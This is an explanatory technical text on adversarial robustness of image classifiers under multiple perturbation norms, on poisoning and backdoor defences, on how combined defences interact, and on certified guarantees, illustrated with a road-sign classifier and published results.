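*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that in some tasks no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. The argument works for a simple version of the road-sign task in which each photograph has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is usually +1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign. The weak features vary a lot between photographs but average 0.02 for stop signs and −0.02 for speed-limit signs. A network can classify signs by the strong feature or by the sum of the weak ones, which averages 200 for stop signs and −200 for speed-limit signs.

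An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature of a stop sign by 0.04, which turns their sum from 200 to −200, but it barely affects the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. A stop sign after the L∞ attack and a speed-limit sign after an L1 attack both have the strong feature of a stop sign and the weak features of a speed-limit sign. The network receives the same features in both cases, so it must misclassify one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%, no better than always answering "stop".

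The trade-off is smaller on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 4/255 under L∞ and about 7.8 under L1. A network trained only against L∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against L1 attacks reached 66.2% under L1. Without a trade-off, a single network could match both figures, and its union accuracy (the share of pictures classified correctly under both attacks) could be as high as 66.2%. The best network trained on both attacks reached 61.1%, about five points lower. Its average accuracy across the two attacks was 64.1%, only slightly above its union accuracy, so most pictures resisted both attacks or neither.

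### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways to extend adversarial training to several norms. Both run a separate attack under each norm on every training picture. The "max" method trains on whichever altered picture gives the largest error, while the "avg" method trains on all of them. The "max" method matches the goal of high union accuracy more closely, because "avg" keeps training on attacks the network already resists. With three norms, both take about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

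Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the norms within a single attack, which they call multi steepest descent:

1. Calculate how each value in the picture affects the network's error.
2. Make three candidate changes. The L∞ candidate moves every value by the same amount, the L2 candidate moves each value in proportion to its effect, and the L1 candidate moves only the most influential values.
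3. Trim each candidate to its own budget.
4. Keep the candidate that causes the largest error, and repeat from there.

On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for this method, 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". Croce and Hein later retrained all three and got 43.9%, 40.1% and 44.0%, so the method no longer beat "max". Maini and colleagues had found "max" hard to tune, and a better attack during training may have fixed that.

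Croce and Hein's own method, E-AT, saves time by leaving out L2. A linear classifier that resists an L∞ budget $\varepsilon_\infty$ and an L1 budget $\varepsilon_1$ also resists L2 changes up to about

$$\varepsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \times \varepsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61$$

which is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, but Croce and Hein found that the rule held approximately. They start from a network that already resists one norm and train it for three more epochs, using either an L1 or an L∞ attack on each batch. The norm with the higher recent error gets chosen more often. If the error rates are 60% under L1 and 40% under L∞, the next batch has a 60% chance of an L1 attack.

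In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) try to preserve a network's L∞ robustness while training it to resist L1 attacks. They make an L∞ and an L1 version of every image in a batch and train on the one with the higher loss, as in "max". For the images that the network still classifies correctly under L∞, they also add a penalty if its predictions for the two versions differ.

RAMP can also recover some clean accuracy. It trains two copies of the network for an epoch from the same starting weights, one normally and the other adversarially. In each layer, it keeps part of the normal update if that update points in roughly the same direction as the adversarial one, then mixes what it keeps with the adversarial update.

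The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

| Method | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Cost relative to one norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "avg" | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | about 3 times |
| "max" | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | about 3 times |
| Multi steepest descent | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | about 2 times |
| E-AT | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | about the same |
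| RAMP | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | between E-AT and "max" |

The best three methods all do far better than training under one norm. Their scores varied between runs by about as much as they differ from each other, so the compute each method needs is a better basis for choosing among them than small differences in accuracy.

Larger networks with extra training data do better still. Croce and Hein raised the union accuracy of an L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2% in three epochs, while its L∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Jiang and Singh started from the same network and, using AutoAttack on the full test set, measured union accuracy of 53.3% with RAMP and 51.6% with E-AT. On ImageNet, their best union accuracy was 29.1%, with budgets of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

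The 53.3% still appears to be the highest published figure at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Newer methods often use other budgets or attacks, so it's hard to tell how much they have improved. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, reports the best union accuracy when combined with RAMP on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. But it uses an L∞ budget of 2/255 in one comparison and an L2 budget of 1.5 in the other. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts with an L∞-trained network and adds two non-norm attacks and then L2, one at a time, so its union accuracy covers a different set of attacks.

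*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) measures the share of images whose classification is provably robust under all three norms. It reports gains over other multi-norm methods of about 20 percentage points on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing one change or applying several

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker chooses one norm for each picture, but an attacker may also combine changes. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L1 budget of 12, there are three possibilities:

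- **Choose one:** change every value by 8/255, or change 12 values completely.
- **Split the budget:** for example, change every value by 4/255 and another 6 values completely.
- **Apply both in full:** change every value by 8/255, then change 12 values completely.

Only the last option fills the "both attacks" cell in the four-cell table used to measure an interaction. Union accuracy can't detect a joint effect between two evasion attacks, because it counts a picture as safe if it survives each attack separately, even if it would fail under the two together.

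Tramèr and Boneh tested the split budget on networks trained with "max".

| Pictures | Attacks | Choose one | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotation with shifting | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation with shifting | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Against a linear classifier, splitting the budget between L∞ and L1 attacks does no more damage than using the stronger attack alone. Each attack does half its damage with half its budget, so an even split does the average of the two full amounts, which can't exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh consider the small drop in the first row consistent with this. The reasoning fails for rotation, because rotating an image half as far may do more than half the damage.

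*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), by Hsiung and colleagues, extends adversarial training to combinations of semantic perturbations, which alter visible properties of a picture such as its colours or angle. When an attacker applies several changes in sequence, each at full strength, the order can affect the result. Suppose an attacker brightens a pixel by 0.3 and also reduces the contrast by halving the pixel's distance from 0.5. If the attacker brightens first, a pixel at 0.8 rises to the maximum of 1 and then falls to 0.75. If the attacker reduces the contrast first, the same pixel falls to 0.65 and then rises to 0.95.

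Order also affects the size of the noise. L∞ noise of 8/255 grows to 12/255 if the attacker then raises the contrast by half, but stays at 8/255 if the attacker adds it last. Three changes have six possible orders and six changes have 720, so a tester usually has to search for a harmful order instead of trying them all. The tester should also recalculate the noise for each order, because noise designed for an upright picture may not work on a rotated one.

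Training against semantic changes can reduce robustness to norm-based attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, trained it separately on each of 21 attacks for three epochs, and compared robustness before and after. Training on norm-based attacks helped against most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-based ones. A company that adds rotated signs to its adversarial training should therefore repeat its L∞ test.

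### When the poison uses a different norm

The same mismatch can occur between adversarial training and poison. Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 that a large enough training budget protects clean accuracy. Their proof holds only if the training budget and the poison are measured in the same norm, and a change that is tiny in one norm can be huge in another.

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 by changing a single pixel in each training picture. The changed pixel had the same position and colour in every picture of a class, and the labels stayed correct. The network learned to rely on that pixel, which ordinary test pictures don't have. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached only 10.61% accuracy on clean pictures, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same kind of network reached 83.02% when trained on an earlier poison that spread faint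 changes over the whole picture.

A pixel has three colour values, so changing each by its full range of 1 has an L∞ size of 1, an L2 size of 1.73 and an L1 size of 3. Adversarial training at 8/255 under L∞ or 0.5 under L2 doesn't cover a change this large. Raising the L∞ budget to 1 would let the training attack replace the whole picture, which would make learning impossible.

An L1 budget of 12 is enough to undo the change, so the proof would protect a network adversarially trained with that budget, provided that training reached a low error. But L1 training has the opposite gap, because a budget of 12 is too small to undo a change of 8/255 to every value, which takes 96.4.

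A tester could check this by training networks on three datasets: clean pictures, pictures with the one-pixel poison, and pictures with a faint L∞ poison. Training on each dataset without adversarial training, and then with adversarial training in each of the three norms, takes 12 networks per seed. If the norms explain the results, L∞ training should restore clean accuracy only on the faint poison, and L1 training only on the one-pixel poison. The tester should also try a poison that combines both changes, because adversarial training in one norm at a time may not counter both.

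### Setting comparable budgets

A network may look weaker under L1 than under L∞ just because the L1 budget is more generous. Jiang and Singh's results for ResNet-18 networks show how much the choice of budget matters. They trained each network in the table below for the budgets in its row.

| L∞, L2 and L1 budgets | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
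| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |

The weakest norm is L1 in the first row, L∞ in the second and L2 in the third. The budgets also affect which training method works better. With an L2 budget of 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, against 35.6% for "max". That fits Croce and Hein's geometry, because training on L1 and L∞ should protect against L2 changes only up to about 0.61.

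The tester should first check that no budget contains another. On CIFAR-10, any L1 budget above 96.4 includes every change allowed by an L∞ budget of 8/255, so a separate L∞ test would be redundant if the L1 attack always found a successful change when one existed. The tester then needs a common standard for setting the budgets. If the attacker needs to avoid notice, people could look at altered pictures and judge when changes under each norm become visible. If the aim is to compare defences, the tester could pick budgets that reduce the accuracy of a reference network by the same amount, such as from 90% to 45%. These methods will give different budgets, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results.

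It is better to measure accuracy at every budget than to rely on a single set of budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) does this with attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network on each picture, so one search gives the accuracy at every budget. Changing the budget from the one RobustBench uses moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under L∞.

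The same measurements can give the union accuracy for any set of budgets. If $d_{i,p}$ is the smallest change found for picture $i$ under norm $p$, then

$$U(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_\infty) = \text{share of pictures with } d_{i,1} > \varepsilon_1,\; d_{i,2} > \varepsilon_2 \text{ and } d_{i,\infty} > \varepsilon_\infty$$

where $d_{i,p}$ is zero for pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack. A tester who publishes these distances lets readers apply their own budgets without running the attacks again. Scionis and colleagues also rank defences by how far each one's accuracy falls below the best defence's over the whole range of budgets. That avoids choosing one budget, but gives weight to budgets that a particular company may not care about.

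### How weak attacks create false transfer

A weak attack under a new norm can make a network seem more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh found this with an L∞-trained network on MNIST, where most pixels are black. The network had learned to ignore any pixel darker than a threshold. An L2 attack could push a black pixel past the threshold, but the first small step of projected gradient descent had no effect, which left the attack with no direction to follow, so the network scored well against it. Attacks that use only the network's answers, and so don't need gradients, reduced its L2 accuracy to 11.3%.

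Training can go wrong in the same way. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L1 projected gradient descent. It resisted that attack reasonably well, but its accuracy was 7.9% under their full set of L1 attacks. The L1-trained network that Croce and Hein tested later kept 59.5%. Basic L1 projected gradient descent changes only one value per step, so it progresses slowly. Tramèr and Boneh's version changes many of the most influential values at once.

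Weak testing has also inflated results within a single norm. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, it lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of 49 defences, 13 of them by more than 10 points, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also invites adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack appears to overestimate robustness.

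Attacks given the same amount of computation can be weaker under one norm than another. With 4,000 passes through the network per picture, Scionis and colleagues' combined attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under L2, but on only 8 under L1. They needed 12,000 passes to do so on all 13 under L1. A tester who limited both norms to 4,000 passes could mistake a weak L1 search for a robust defence.

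Before claiming that robustness has transferred to a new norm, the tester should run both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks under that norm. If a gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. The tester should also increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling, and try the same attacks on an undefended network, where accuracy should drop close to zero at the usual perturbation budgets.

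## Testing several defences together

Suppose the company with the road-sign network filters its training data, uses adversarial training and installs a detector in the car. It can't calculate the combined benefit by adding up what each achieves alone, because the defences may achieve more or less together.

### Why protection does not simply add

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of adversarial examples, and the car rejects any picture that either detector flags. An adversarial example gets through only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, that happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both fail on the same pictures, it happens 20% of the time and the second detector adds nothing. In general, with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the failures, the pair misses

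$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. As with union accuracy, the tester has to run both detectors on the same pictures to find the overlap.

The pair also raises more false alarms. If each detector independently rejects 5% of ordinary signs, the pair rejects 9.75%. To bring that back to 5%, the company has to make each detector less sensitive, so that it rejects only about 2.5%. Each will then miss more attacks, perhaps 30%. The pair misses 9% if the detectors miss attacks independently, but 30% if they miss the same ones, which is worse than one detector at its original setting.

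Defences can also interfere with each other during training if they change the same objective. One example is combining adversarial training with group fairness training, which aims to make a model treat different groups of people alike. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training examples while fairness training moves it closer, so training a network for both requires a compromise.

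One defence can also remove a signal that another depends on. The German X-ray testers had fitted their detector to one classifier, and the detector did badly after poisoned retraining changed that classifier. Sometimes an extra defence has no effect, as when the same testers added feature denoising to FFGSM.

Two defences that fail separately can also succeed together. In *Amulet*'s film-review experiment, private training stopped a backdoor with 67 poisoned sentences but not one with 3,367. Suppose a filter removed 98% of the 3,367. The remaining 67 would still make the backdoor work 98.9% of the time on an undefended model, so the filter would look useless by itself. With both defences, the success rate should fall to about 2%, provided the filter does not alter the clean data.

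### Weak defences against an attacker who adapts

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested researchers' early hope that several weak defences would make a strong one. Two of their three combinations had parts that their designers had chosen to work well together, and the third combined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker, who knew about all the defences, could beat every part and every combination with small changes to the input.

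With two detectors in place, this attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that meets four conditions:

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad D_1(x+\delta) < \tau_1, \quad D_2(x+\delta) < \tau_2$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the detectors' suspicion scores, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the scores at which they reject a picture. The attacker can combine the conditions into one error measure and use projected gradient descent as before. Each detector rules out some changes, but a picture has thousands of pixel values, so many changes usually remain. The attacker also searches for pictures that both detectors miss. A miss rate of 4% under an older attack is therefore little guide to the miss rate under an attack designed for the pair.

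*ATHENA* (2020) reports more encouraging results. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Its experiments suggested that two or three transformations would rarely work against every type of attack, but that those in a larger, more varied set could compensate for one another's weaknesses. This supports using many transformations against attackers who don't know about them. Tests of the ensemble also have to include an attack optimised against the combined answer, since an attacker who knows about the defence can do this.

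An adaptive attack is an adequate test only if it targets whatever makes the particular defence work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively.

More recent tests of combined defences are more careful. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tuned their evasion attack separately for each defence and combination, ran up to four versions of it, and reported the lowest accuracy. In some combinations, the defence against evasion remained effective. On pictures of clothing, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 76.6% by itself and 79.4% when they added explanations of its answers and a watermark in its outputs. Neither addition is meant to stop evasion, so the result shows only that they did not reduce robustness.

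### How added components hide gradients

An added component can raise measured robust accuracy without making the network any harder to fool if it stalls projected gradient descent, as happened with the MNIST network that ignored dark pixels. Suppose the company rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A pixel at 0.54 becomes 0.5, and would still become 0.5 if raised to 0.541, so the attack calculates that changing it has no effect. But raising it to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6, which might change the label.

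Other components hide gradients in different ways, and each needs its own change to the attack.

| Component | Why the attack stalls | How to change the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or compression | tiny changes have no effect on the output | calculate gradients as if the component left the picture unchanged |
| Random resizing or noise | the best direction differs on every run | average the gradients over many random runs |
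| Extremely confident outputs | the gradient is too small to calculate accurately | use the raw scores that the network later turns into probabilities |

For example, suppose the network's robust accuracy is 30% without rounding and 75% with it. If the attack ignores rounding when it calculates gradients, but still checks every adversarial example on the complete system, accuracy might fall to 31%. Rounding then provides only one point of real protection, and the other 44 points of the apparent gain came from the first attack stalling.

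Some warning signs apply to any component. Robust accuracy should never rise when the attacker gets a larger budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing. The tester should also attack a copy of the system without the new component and try the resulting adversarial examples on the complete system. If these succeed more often than a direct attack, the component is probably hiding gradients.

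According to *SoK*, the 2023 review by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, private training can give a false impression of robustness by making gradients useless to the attacker. The network remains open to attacks that don't use gradients.

### Overfitting and memorisation as a common cause

Private training is meant to protect the people in the training data, so its effect on evasion is a side effect. The 2023 review conjectures that overfitting and memorisation explain such side effects generally. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training example:

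$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big(f_S(x_i) = y_i\big) - P\big(f_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

Here $f_S$ is a network trained on the whole set $S$, and $f_{S \setminus i}$ is one trained without example $i$. Suppose a photograph shows a badly faded stop sign. If networks trained on it classify it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 30% of the time, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.65.

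The review lists factors that affect overfitting or memorisation, such as the size of the training set, the number of parameters in the model and the distance from training examples to the decision boundary. To predict a side effect, the tester finds the factors that a defence and a risk share. For example, private training tends to bring the boundary closer to the training examples, and evasion is easier when the boundary is close, so private training should make evasion easier. Most published results fit this prediction, although one study found that private training can also produce robust networks with the right settings. If the shared factors predict opposite effects, the tester gives priority to those that the attack exploits directly.

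Duddu, Szyller and Asokan tested two new predictions on census records. One was that group fairness makes it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the records from a model's answers. With ten attributes per person, fairness training raised the reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, but lowered the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 attributes, the error was 0.93 with or without fairness training. The researchers had expected the effect to shrink, because extra attributes make reconstruction harder anyway.

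The other prediction was that publishing explanations of a model's answers helps an attacker learn overall facts about its training data. The attacker had to tell whether women made up half of the training records or some other share, and did better than guessing for most shares using only the explanations. This shows that explanations leak information, but not that they increase the risk, because the test didn't include an attacker who saw only the model's ordinary answers.

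The detailed results of this test also don't fit the prediction neatly. With one type of explanation, the attacker's accuracy fell from 81% for 15 attributes to 50% for 35. But in a separate test of model size, the attacker reached 70% on the largest network with the same type of explanation. If that test used all 42 attributes, as the main one did, its result contradicts the downward trend.

The review describes its framework as showing correlation, not causation. It also found too few factors linked to poisoning to predict how adversarial training affects it. The company could use the framework to choose which side effects to test, but it would help little with poisoning and evasion combined.

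### Predicting whether two defences conflict

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan later developed Def\Con, a method for predicting whether one defence will make another ineffective. It involves sorting defences by whether they act before, during or after training, then answering up to four questions about a pair.

1. **Do both defences act at the same stage?** If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
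2. **Does the defence applied later change the whole model or dataset?** If so, predict a conflict, because it will override the earlier defence. If it changes only some examples, or nothing, predict no conflict.
3. **Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness in the model?** If so, go to question 4. If not, predict no conflict.
4. **Does the later defence reduce that weakness?** If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict no conflict.

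For example, a company might watermark its network and then use adversarial training. This kind of watermark is a backdoor that the company puts in its own network so that it can later prove somebody copied it. The company adds a pattern to some of its training pictures and gives them a label of its choice. If a rival's network responds to the pattern in the same way, the rival probably copied the company's network.

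The company adds the watermark before training, and adversarial training acts during it, so question 1 leads to question 3. The watermark relies on the network's vulnerability to backdoors. Def\Con treats adversarial training as reducing that vulnerability, so it predicts a conflict. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) had already tested this pair and found that adversarial training weakened the watermark.

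However, the answer to question 4 should depend on the watermark. Duddu and colleagues cite a study that avoided the conflict by making watermarks from adversarial examples with a larger budget than the one used in training. This agrees with the earlier backdoor experiments, in which adversarial training removed faint triggers but could leave a bold sticker working or even strengthen it. Duddu and colleagues used a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels as the watermark in their own experiments, but they didn't test whether it conflicts with adversarial training and relied on the earlier study for that conflict.

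For comparison, they used a simpler rule that predicts a conflict only if both defences act at the same stage. The table shows how often each method was right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for pairs with and without a conflict, so the many pairs without one don't dominate the score.

| Pairs | Method | Right when no conflict | Right when conflict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
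| 8 from earlier studies | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 8 from earlier studies | simpler rule | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new pairs | simpler rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

The simpler rule is easy to beat, since always predicting "no conflict" would score 50%. The result on the eight earlier pairs is also weak evidence, because the developers used earlier studies to refine Def\Con. The new pairs are a better test, but they include only eight conflicts. Def\Con detected five of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 86% for its detection rate.

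All five detected conflicts are also of the same type, a backdoor watermark followed by a defence against backdoors. Such conflicts are real but easy to predict. In three of them, the testers used the same white patch for the watermark and the attack. After retraining on clean pictures of clothing, for example, the patch worked 10.2% of the time, so the defence succeeded and the watermark failed.

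Def\Con missed three conflicts:

- Fairness training stopped a fingerprinting method from recognising copies of the model. This method depends on the position of the decision boundary, which fairness training may have moved.
- A watermark in the training data weakened another in the model's outputs, though only on pictures of faces. Different settings raised the second watermark's success from 62% to 70%. Duddu and colleagues counted this as close enough to the original 78%, which raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy from 81% to 86%.
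- Pruning removed much of the benefit of adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing, and from 37.4% to zero on faces. No setting they tried prevented this.

The pruning conflict matters most to a company worried about both backdoors and evasion. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the same parts of the network may store both the backdoor and what the network learned from adversarial examples. Clean accuracy casts some doubt on this explanation, because it was higher with both defences than with either alone, and almost the same as for an undefended network.

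| Pictures | No defence | Adversarial training | Pruning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.0% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| Faces | 80.3% | 73.4% | 65.4% | 80.3% |

If pruning had only removed useful parts of the network, clean accuracy would probably have fallen. Shafahi and colleagues saw a similar gain in clean accuracy and loss of robustness when ordinary retraining undid adversarial training. A repeat of the experiment should therefore measure robust accuracy immediately before and after pruning, to check whether another step removed the robustness.

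The experiments also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, such as adversarial training with private training. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten, on the grounds that the later defence overrides the earlier one. These predictions are untested, so the company should check any such pair itself.

### Combining defences against backdoors

Duddu and colleagues did not combine their two defences against backdoors, because both have the same aim. The results for each defence alone suggest the combination would be worth testing. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, with the standard deviation over five runs.

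| Pictures | No defence | Retraining the last layers on clean pictures | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 99.95% | 9.9% ± 0.2 | 66.4% ± 21.3 |
| Faces | 99.98% | 56.6% ± 37.8 | 8.6% ± 16.4 |

Retraining worked much better on clothing and pruning much better on faces, so a company that didn't know which would suit its road signs might want to use both. Fine-pruning, an existing defence, combines them by pruning the network and then retraining it on clean pictures. A test of the combination would need many seeds because the standard deviations are large.

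Milakovic's thesis *Backdoor defenses* (2021) uses GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign images. The defences it covers include fine-pruning, activation clustering, spectral signatures and a defence based on data provenance, meaning where each training example came from.

Knowing what evidence each defence uses should help a tester choose which ones to combine. Activation clustering checks whether the network's internal responses to pictures with one label form two separate groups. Spectral signatures identify pictures that stand out along the direction in which those responses vary most. Both need poisoned pictures to look unusual inside the network, so poison designed to look normal there could get past both. A provenance check relies instead on knowing which contractor supplied each picture, so that the company can test whether leaving out one contractor's pictures improves the network.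 Pairing activation clustering with a provenance check is therefore more likely to cover separate failures than pairing it with spectral signatures.

The company should still measure the overlap directly by recording which poisoned pictures each filter misses and how many clean ones it removes. It should also run the filters in both orders, because removing some of the poison can make the rest harder to find.

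### Certificates for training and use together

A joint certificate proves that no attack within stated limits on the training data and the input can change the network's answer.

PECAN (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) builds on the majority vote described earlier, in which each network trains on a separate pile of pictures. It adds an existing evasion certificate for each network. Suppose 70 of 100 networks vote "stop" and 30 vote "speed limit", and the certificate protects 64 of the "stop" votes against changes to the sign within the chosen budget. An attacker who alters the sign might switch the other 6, leaving 64 votes against 36. Each poisoned photograph can corrupt one more network, so 14 poisoned photographs could then force a tie, compared with 20 if the sign were unaltered.

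The method that gives the company this guarantee also reduces accuracy, because each network sees only 1% of the training pictures. Using more piles limits the influence of each poisoned picture but makes the individual networks less accurate.

RAB (Weber and colleagues, 2023) instead applies randomised smoothing to the training set. It trains many networks on noisy copies of the data and takes a vote. A clearer majority again gives a larger radius $r$, but this radius has to cover the changes $\delta_i$ to all the poisoned pictures together:

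$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2} < r$$

If $r$ is 1, the guarantee covers up to 99 poisoned pictures when the trigger has an L2 size of 0.1, but only 3 when the size is 0.5. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the training pictures harder to learn from.

BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) trains each network on a small random sample of the data and randomly changes some of the values. Suppose 60 of 60,000 training pictures are poisoned and each network trains on 100 pictures drawn at random from the full set. The chance that a network's sample contains no poison is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. Randomly changing values in both the training data and the incoming picture extends the guarantee to triggers that alter a limited number of values. Small samples and random changes both tend to reduce accuracy.

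*FullCert* (2024) aims for a deterministic guarantee across training and use, without estimating votes from random samples. Methods of this type calculate the range of weights that tampered data could produce after each training step, then the range of answers those weights could give. These ranges must include every possible outcome, but they usually include impossible ones too. They can become so wide that they prove nothing, even for a safe network.

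In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by putting the possible changes to the data, every training step and the final test into a single optimisation problem. Its exact solution gives both the most harmful poison and a proof that nothing worse is possible. So far they have achieved this only for small linear models. Their attacker can change the training data but not the inputs the trained model receives, so the result isn't a joint certificate. It also applies to only one random seed and one order of training examples, so the company would need a new proof if it retrained with another seed.

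In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a framework that combines random sampling with noise on the pictures, the labels and the incoming input. It uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. If tampering can shift the distribution of the randomised data and input only slightly, it can change the vote only slightly. The method reproduces several earlier certificates exactly as special cases. In experiments, they certified random sampling with three kinds of noise against poisoning limited by a general norm, which they say nobody had done before.

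These certificates are hard to rank because their budgets measure different things. PECAN counts poisoned pictures, RAB adds up the size of the changes, and BagFlip counts both poisoned pictures and altered values. To compare them, the company should choose one realistic attack, such as a given trigger on 50 photographs, and check which methods cover it. It should then report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee against that attack. It should also compare the system's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network trained on the same data, to show how much accuracy is lost by using the defence.

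### A removal test

To find out whether the company needs every defence, the tester can measure the system with no defences, with each defence alone, with all of them, and with each one removed in turn. This covers all eight combinations of three defences, but only 14 of the 64 combinations of six. This table gives invented accuracies for the road-sign network when its training data is poisoned and it faces an evasion attack. A rejected adversarial example counts as a success.

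| Defences in place | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Filter | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.45 |
| Detector | 0.30 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 0.55 |
| Filter and detector | 0.35 |
| Adversarial training and detector | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.54 |

The defences add 5, 35 and 20 points when used separately. All three together reach an accuracy of 0.54, below the 0.70 expected from summing those gains. Comparing the last row with each of the three above it shows how much each defence adds when the other two are present.

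| Defence | Gain alone | Loss when removed from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5 points | 10 points |
| Adversarial training | 35 points | 19 points |
| Detector | 20 points | −1 point |

The detector looks useful alone but adds no protection when the other two defences are in place, perhaps because it catches attacks that adversarial training already resists. The filter provides twice as much protection in combination as it does alone. The company could remove the detector, unless it also protects against something this test doesn't measure.

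A team should remove only one defence at a time and test again before removing another. If two filters catch the same poison, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would let that poison through.

As in the earlier tests, the tester must redesign the attacks for each set of defences. Removing the filter or adversarial training also means training a new network, so the eight rows need four networks for each seed. The tester must fit the detector to each network separately. The results should include accuracy under attack, clean accuracy, backdoor success and the share of ordinary signs that the system rejects.
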